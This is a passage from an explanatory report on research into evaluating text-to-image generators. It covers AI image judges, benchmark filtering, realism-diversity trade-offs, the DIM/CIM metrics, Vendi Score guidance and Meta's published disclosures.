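Hall co-authored two later papers on AI models that judge images. The first, by Chen and colleagues in 2025, presents a method called MT2IE, in which the model that judges the images also writes the test prompts. The figures below come from the paper's August 2026 revision, which lists Hall fifth of eight authors.

The researchers first compared AI judges with existing human ratings of 800 images from five older generators. The best judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ratings, while CLIPScore had 0.28. A correlation of 1 would mean the judge ranked the images exactly as people did. The judge scores an image by its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. A uniform bias towards "yes" would raise every score but would not necessarily change the ranking, so the shortcut that Ross and colleagues found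 is less of a problem here.

Next, the judge wrote four starting prompts and made each one harder over several rounds, for 20 prompts in all. Chen and colleagues used these prompts to rank eight generators and compared their ranking with the official ones from three benchmarks, which use between 553 and 2,100 prompts. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of generators in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average values were 0.63, 0.67 and 0.59. At 0.63, about 23 of the 28 pairs were in the same order. The strongest existing metric, given 20 prompts sampled from each benchmark, reached 0.51, 0.65 and 0.44.

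Those official rankings come from automatic metrics, so the second test shows that MT2IE agrees with other software. The evidence on whether it agrees with people comes from the 800 rated images, and the paper gives one correlation for all the raters together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that writes its own test might favour prompts that are easy for it to check.

Hall is third of six authors on the other paper, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), which tests how often AI judges agree with people. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation, and each pair has a preferred response. For the three generation tasks, the researchers first removed the pairs on which almost all of nine AI judges agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale.

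The researchers removed a pair if its highest and lowest ratings were more than four points apart, if its average was close to the middle of the scale, or if the vote was tied. This left about half the pairs. The annotators agreed 95.6% of the time on the remaining pairs, but that figure is partly a result of removing pairs on which they disagreed, so it doesn't estimate how often people agree about generated images in general.

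Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge of the text-to-image pairs in the test, choosing the image that people preferred 74.4% of the time. GPT-5 scored 70.5%, GPT-4o 60.3%, and CLIPScore 51.0%, which is barely better than chance. Newer models have since overtaken these judges, so the scores reflect the state of the field in late 2025. Hu and colleagues concluded that human evaluation remained essential and left preferences that involve bias to future versions of the benchmark.

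### Do AI judges contradict the earlier advice?

In 2024, Hall and colleagues warned against letting a majority vote hide disagreement. Multimodal RewardBench 2 uses a majority vote and discards the pairs with the strongest disagreement. The paper does not discuss whether this departs from the earlier advice. In this report's analysis, Hall's position in the middle of both later author lists gives no reason to think she changed her mind.

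The annotator study was about how opinions vary, so disagreement was part of the result. A benchmark for judges, however, needs an answer key, and it would make little sense to mark a judge wrong on a question that people can't settle. If the prompt is for three dogs and one image shows two, where the annotators live should hardly matter. The filtering is reasonable for clear cases like this and is compatible with the earlier advice.

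But the filter can also settle disputed cases in the majority's favour. Suppose three people compare a stereotyped picture of an African street with a plainer one, on a scale where low ratings favour the stereotyped one. Two outsiders give it 1 and 2, and someone who lives in the region gives it 5. The highest and lowest ratings are four points apart and the average is 2.7, so the pair passes every filter. The answer key then lists the stereotyped picture as better, and a judge that agrees with the local annotator loses a point.

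A high score on the benchmark is also weak evidence of how a judge handles the disputed pairs that the filter removed. Developers are likely to use judges on such pairs anyway. Hu and colleagues had judges pick the best of eight responses, and found that judges with higher benchmark scores generally made better choices. But they measured the quality of those choices with other benchmarks, which were not designed to show whether people in different regions would agree.

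The conflict with the 2024 advice is greater for visual appeal. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues changed the instructions so that MT2IE rated how pleasing images were. It ranked eight generators much as a popular aesthetics model did, with a $\tau$ of 0.79, but agreement on individual images was only 0.32. The comparison used no new human ratings, even though annotators in the earlier study had disagreed more about appeal than about similarity. The instructions list what the judge should consider, such as sharpness and pleasant colours, which partly meets the request for stated assumptions, but they don't specify whose idea of pleasant colours to use.

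Chen and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several AI judges in future work. This might cancel out random errors, but it wouldn't help if all the judges had learned the same stereotypes. A more informative test would keep the disputed pairs in a separate set and compare each judge with annotators from each region. If a judge agreed with outsiders on 85% of pairs and with local people on 65%, the developer would know that its judgements were closer to those of outsiders.

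## Realism against diversity, and what developers should do

Hall and her co-authors argue that as image generators have become more realistic and better at following prompts, their images have become less diverse. They want developers to measure all three properties while a model is still in training. The evidence for a trade-off within a single model is strong. The claim that diversity has fallen as realism has improved with each new generation of models is less certain, because it depends on the models, photographs and metrics compared.

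### Mapping the trade-off

A Pareto front is the set of results where one property cannot improve without another getting worse. Suppose version A of a model scores 0.8 for realism and 0.3 for diversity, B scores 0.6 and 0.5, C scores 0.4 and 0.6, and D scores 0.5 and 0.4. B scores higher than D on both, so a developer can discard D. The other three form the front, because none of them scores higher than another on both.

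In *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) drew Pareto fronts for seven generators. Four were text-to-image models: LDM 1.5, 2.1, XL and XL-Turbo, a faster model derived from XL. The other three could also take an image as input. The team measured realism with precision, diversity with recall (the share of real images that fall close to a generated one) and consistency with DSG. Hall and her co-authors had rejected recall in *DIG In*, but the fronts looked much the same when the team replaced it with coverage.

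The team also measured how much the images made from a single prompt differed from one another, a kind of variation that recall can miss. PerCo, a generator that reconstructs compressed photographs, had the highest recall of the three image-input models because its reconstructions were as varied as the originals, but its images of any one photograph were nearly identical.

For each model, the team varied the settings that affect the trade-off. The most powerful was the guidance scale, which they set between 1.01 and 12.5 for most of the LDMs. In simplified form, it works like this:

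$$Y = w\,g(Z,p) + (1-w)\,g(Z,\varnothing)$$

Here $g$ is the generator, $Z$ is random noise, $p$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $w$ is the guidance scale. When $w$ is 1, the second term disappears. When $w$ is 7.5, the result is 7.5 times the prompted output minus 6.5 times the unprompted one, which exaggerates whatever the prompt contributed. If a model associates "car in Africa" with dirt roads, guidance can exaggerate that association.

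Raising the guidance scale usually improved consistency and realism but reduced diversity. The largest gains in consistency came between 1.01 and 3.0, and realism mostly stopped improving above 7.5. Generating many images and keeping those with the highest CLIPScores had a similar but weaker effect.

### Did newer models give up diversity?

On COCO's captioned photographs, the older LDM 1.5 and 2.1 were the most diverse of the text-to-image models, and XL was the most consistent. XL-Turbo had the highest precision, but was only slightly more realistic than LDM 2.1 and much less diverse. Astolfi and colleagues concluded that no model was best and that the choice should depend on the use. A researcher generating pictures to train another model might prefer LDM 1.5, while someone who needs one picture that matches a detailed prompt might prefer XL.

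XL's realism score depended on the feature extractor. With Inception v3, XL was far from the Pareto front for realism and diversity. With DreamSim, a newer extractor designed to match human judgements of similarity, XL scored as the most realistic of the four models. The researchers suspect that XL's images lacked fine detail, which Inception v3 is sensitive to.

The results on GeoDE fit the historical claim less well. LDM 1.5 generally had the best combinations of precision and recall in every region, so by these measures the newer models had lost diversity without becoming more realistic, although their consistency had improved.

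XL brought Africa's results for diversity and consistency closer to those of Europe and the Americas, but that improvement shrank or disappeared in XL-Turbo, the faster version. A company that tested XL and then released XL-Turbo could therefore lose the improvement without noticing. Differences between regions also widened at the settings that gave the most realistic images.

### Unprompted variety and variety on request

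Diversity is hard to judge unless someone specifies what should vary. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, asked people which of two sets of eight images was more diverse. Their answers matched the expected ones only 26.7% of the time when the question named no attribute, and 53.3% when it did. Asking people to count the variants first, such as the different chair materials, raised this to 77.9%. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, criticise Astolfi and colleagues for measuring diversity with prompts that neither call for variation nor control it.

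*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025), on which Hall is joint last author, avoids much of this problem by naming the attributes. Its Does-It Metric (DIM) measures whether a model varies its output without being asked to, and its Can-It Metric (CIM) measures whether the model can produce a particular variant on request. A DIM prompt might be "a table in a living room", and a CIM prompt might be "a glass table in a living room".

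A vision-language model then estimates the probability that each image shows each variant, such as a glass, metal or wooden table. For a prompt $p$ and an attribute $a$, the score is

$$S(p,a) = \bar{s}(a) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{b \neq a}\bar{s}(b)$$

where $\bar{s}(a)$ is the average probability of attribute $a$ across the images and $K$ is the number of alternatives of that type. The two summary scores are

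$$\text{DIM} = 1 - \text{mean}\,|S(p_{\text{plain}},a)| \qquad \text{CIM} = \text{mean}\;S(p_a,a)$$

where $p_{\text{plain}}$ mentions no attribute and $p_a$ asks for attribute $a$. Suppose the unprompted tables average 0.8 for wood, 0.3 for metal and 0.1 for glass. The score for wood is 0.8 minus the average of 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.6. Metal gets −0.15 and glass −0.45. The average size of the three, ignoring the signs, is 0.4, so DIM is 0.6. If a request for a glass table then produces averages of 0.9 for glass, 0.2 for wood and 0.1 for metal, CIM for that request is 0.75.

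The benchmark covers 30 concepts and 494 attributes, with 930 plain prompts and 14,641 detailed ones. All four models ran at a guidance scale of 7.5:

| Model | Parameters | DIM | CIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM 2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues describe a trade-off that appears as models grow. DIM falls with each increase in size, but CIM rises only up to the 8.1-billion-parameter model and is lower for FLUX.1-dev, the largest. The four models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

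The evidence on guidance is cleaner because it comes from a single model. Raising Flow-Int's guidance scale from 2.0 to 7.5 lowered DIM from 0.839 to 0.802 and raised CIM from 0.261 to 0.315. That drop in DIM is larger than the DIM difference between the smallest and largest models in the table.

DIM also has two weaknesses. It treats an even split as ideal, so a model would need to show military aircraft as often as passenger aircraft to get the top score. A model could also score well if its images showed none of the listed attributes clearly, because all the probabilities would be similarly low. The higher DIM at low guidance may therefore partly reflect less distinct images.

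The researchers excluded people from the benchmark by removing captions containing words such as "woman" and "child", and they say their work does not address how varied depictions of people should be. An even split is a questionable target even for aircraft, and applying it to ethnicity or disability would require an ethical argument that the researchers do not make.

### Is it enough that users can ask?

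A model's tendency to draw wooden tables may seem harmless if it can draw a glass one on request. A user who wants one picture cannot see how varied the model's output is, and may be happy with a typical table. Some of the models' tendencies are easy to override with a prompt. For example, they rarely produced military aircraft or flying birds unprompted, but some could do so when asked.

However, asking doesn't always work. All four models put pillows and blankets on beds that were supposed to have none. LDM 3.5 Large often drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but struggled to do so on request. Users also have to know what is missing. Someone unfamiliar with Nigerian cities may not think to ask for a paved road. Few users could carry out the detailed audit in which Sureddy and colleagues found the change of wording that made backgrounds more diverse.

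Defaults matter most when many images reach people who didn't choose the prompts, as with textbook pictures or training data for another model. Astolfi and colleagues were mainly concerned with training data, so their argument for diversity is partly about usefulness and would apply even if no group were treated unfairly.

### Changing the data or the generation process

One possible remedy is to change the training data. Teotia and colleagues trained a version of Flow-Int on CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, and applied the same attribute scores to the training images and the generated ones. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. In both sets of images, for instance, ceramic bowls were common and wooden bowls were rare.

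Flying birds were an exception. They were fairly common in the training images, but the model seldom generated them from plain prompts, so adding more examples may not always help. The correlation also comes from one model and one dataset. Because the same software scored both sets of images, any consistent errors it made could have raised the correlation.

Another remedy changes how a model generates images without changing the model itself. In *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (2024), Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues steered each new image away from earlier ones. The paper lists Hall and Reyhane Askari Hemmat as equal contributors, so it is stronger evidence of Hall's views than her position as second author suggests.

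The method relies on the Vendi Score, which estimates how many different images a set effectively contains. The researchers build a table of the similarity between every pair of $n$ images, divide it by $n$ and calculate its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to 1:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

Four identical images score 1, and four completely dissimilar ones score 4. Two identical pairs with nothing in common score 2.

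A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into an image over many steps. At every fifth step, the method estimates what the finished image will look like and adjusts the direction of the next change:

$$\nabla \log p(x \mid y) + \alpha\,\nabla \text{VS}(\hat{x}, X_f) - \beta\,\nabla \text{VS}(\hat{x}, X_r)$$

The first term steers the image towards prompt $y$, as the model ordinarily does. The second pushes the predicted image $\hat{x}$ away from earlier generated images, $X_f$. The third pulls it towards a few real photographs, $X_r$, so that the added variety doesn't produce implausible objects. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the strength of the push and the pull.

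The team tested each part separately on GeoDE. F1 combines precision and recall into one score and is high only when both are high:

| Method | Precision, average | Recall, average | CLIPScore, average | F1, average | F1, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.413 | 0.337 | 0.242 | 0.364 | 0.322 |
| Earlier images only | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.180 | 0.399 | 0.356 |
| Real photographs only | 0.431 | 0.464 | 0.261 | 0.446 | 0.427 |
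| Both | 0.424 | 0.493 | 0.254 | 0.455 | 0.444 |

Using both parts raised F1 for Africa, the worst-performing region, by 38%. On its own, steering away from earlier images increased diversity but reduced realism and consistency. The real photographs produced about nine tenths of the gain in average F1, even though the method used only two per object.

Those photographs came from the same dataset as the test images, so the model may have learned partly to imitate GeoDE's photographic style. Choosing photographs from the region in the prompt made little difference to most scores, which fits this explanation. The average F1 on DollarStreet also rose, from 0.448 to 0.497. Askari Hemmat and colleagues say a human evaluation is needed to capture people's own views of the method's effects.

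### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Within one model, the trade-off between realism and diversity from raising guidance seems hard to avoid, but a better model or method can improve both. Vendi Score guidance improved average precision, recall and CLIPScore together, although its users must still choose how much weight to give the real photographs, since more weight raised precision and lowered recall.

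Comparisons of newer models give mixed results. When Albuquerque and colleagues had people compare the diversity of five models, Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest, ahead of older systems such as Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2, which is good evidence that newer models are not always less diverse. But FLUX.1-dev, which is related to Flux 1.1, had the lowest DIM of the four models that Teotia and colleagues tested, and it was among the models that lacked geographical diversity in the *GeoDiv* study by Basu and colleagues. A model can be more diverse than its competitors and still leave out much of the real world's variety. Astolfi and colleagues left open whether better models could overcome the trade-off.

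### Testing during development

EvalGIM, a library from Hall and colleagues, is their most practical proposal. Its four ready-made tests examine trade-offs, results by group, the stability of model rankings and performance on different kinds of prompt. A developer can run a test by supplying a list of model names, or build the library into a training system to track a model's progress.

Hall and colleagues used it to follow a new model through 650,000 training steps. Consistency rose until about step 450,000 and then levelled off. Precision fell slightly throughout, while diversity rose a little and then slipped. They concluded that the trade-offs were "not always zero-sum". Sample images gained finer detail and more realistic shapes even as precision fell. A developer who stopped training when precision began to drop would have missed these improvements, so developers need to check the scores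 against the images.

The test of prompt types showed that the choice of training captions can affect regional results. Developers often replace the untidy captions on web images with detailed ones written by an AI model. Hall and colleagues compared models trained on original captions, rewritten captions and a mixture of both. The mixture gave better precision and coverage across datasets, and leaving out the original captions could be especially harmful on GeoDE and ImageNet. A developer who tested only with detailed prompts might miss that loss, because rewritten captions helped most with prompts in a similar style.

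### What Meta reports and who should test

Meta's own releases show little sign of these tests. *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) announced an image generator from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which includes Hall's laboratory. The post reports that Muse Image ranked second for text-to-image generation on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences, and gives results from internal comparisons of its features, but it includes no test of diversity, regional performance or fairness. *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) says that the training data covers "multiple languages and geographies", but gives no breakdown by region. Meta may have run such tests privately or published them elsewhere.

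Preference rankings are a poor substitute because people on such leaderboards usually choose between individual images, so a model that always drew the same attractive table could do well. In the launch post, Meta also describes generating several images and keeping the best, which improved quality up to a point. Astolfi and colleagues found that similar filtering reduced diversity, but Meta doesn't say in the post whether that happened here.

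An outside proposal would divide the work between the providers of general-purpose models and the deployers, the companies that build products with them. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), Raman, Shen and colleagues argue that nobody can remove bias from a general-purpose model once and for all, because what counts as fair depends on how the model is used. For example, a language model that could not produce racist wording might also be unable to find racist clauses in old property deeds. The researchers want providers to fund research into how their design decisions affect later uses, and to disclose which companies use their models. Deployers would report who their users are, what they use the system for and how it personalises its answers, and would carry out varied evaluations.

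Under the proposal, information about users' ethnicity or sexuality could expose them to surveillance, so Raman and colleagues recommend collecting as little of it as possible and keeping it separate from other data. Meta would have both sets of duties for Muse Image, because it supplies the model and runs the apps that use it.

Their approach also suggests a use for Pareto fronts. A provider could publish a model's results at several guidance scales, and a deployer could choose the setting that suits its product. A textbook publisher might accept some loss of realism for more varied street scenes, while a company illustrating a repair manual might want the most consistent images. Each deployer would still need to test its own prompts after release, because a front measured on GeoDE's everyday objects is weak evidence of how the model depicts a classroom or a car engine.
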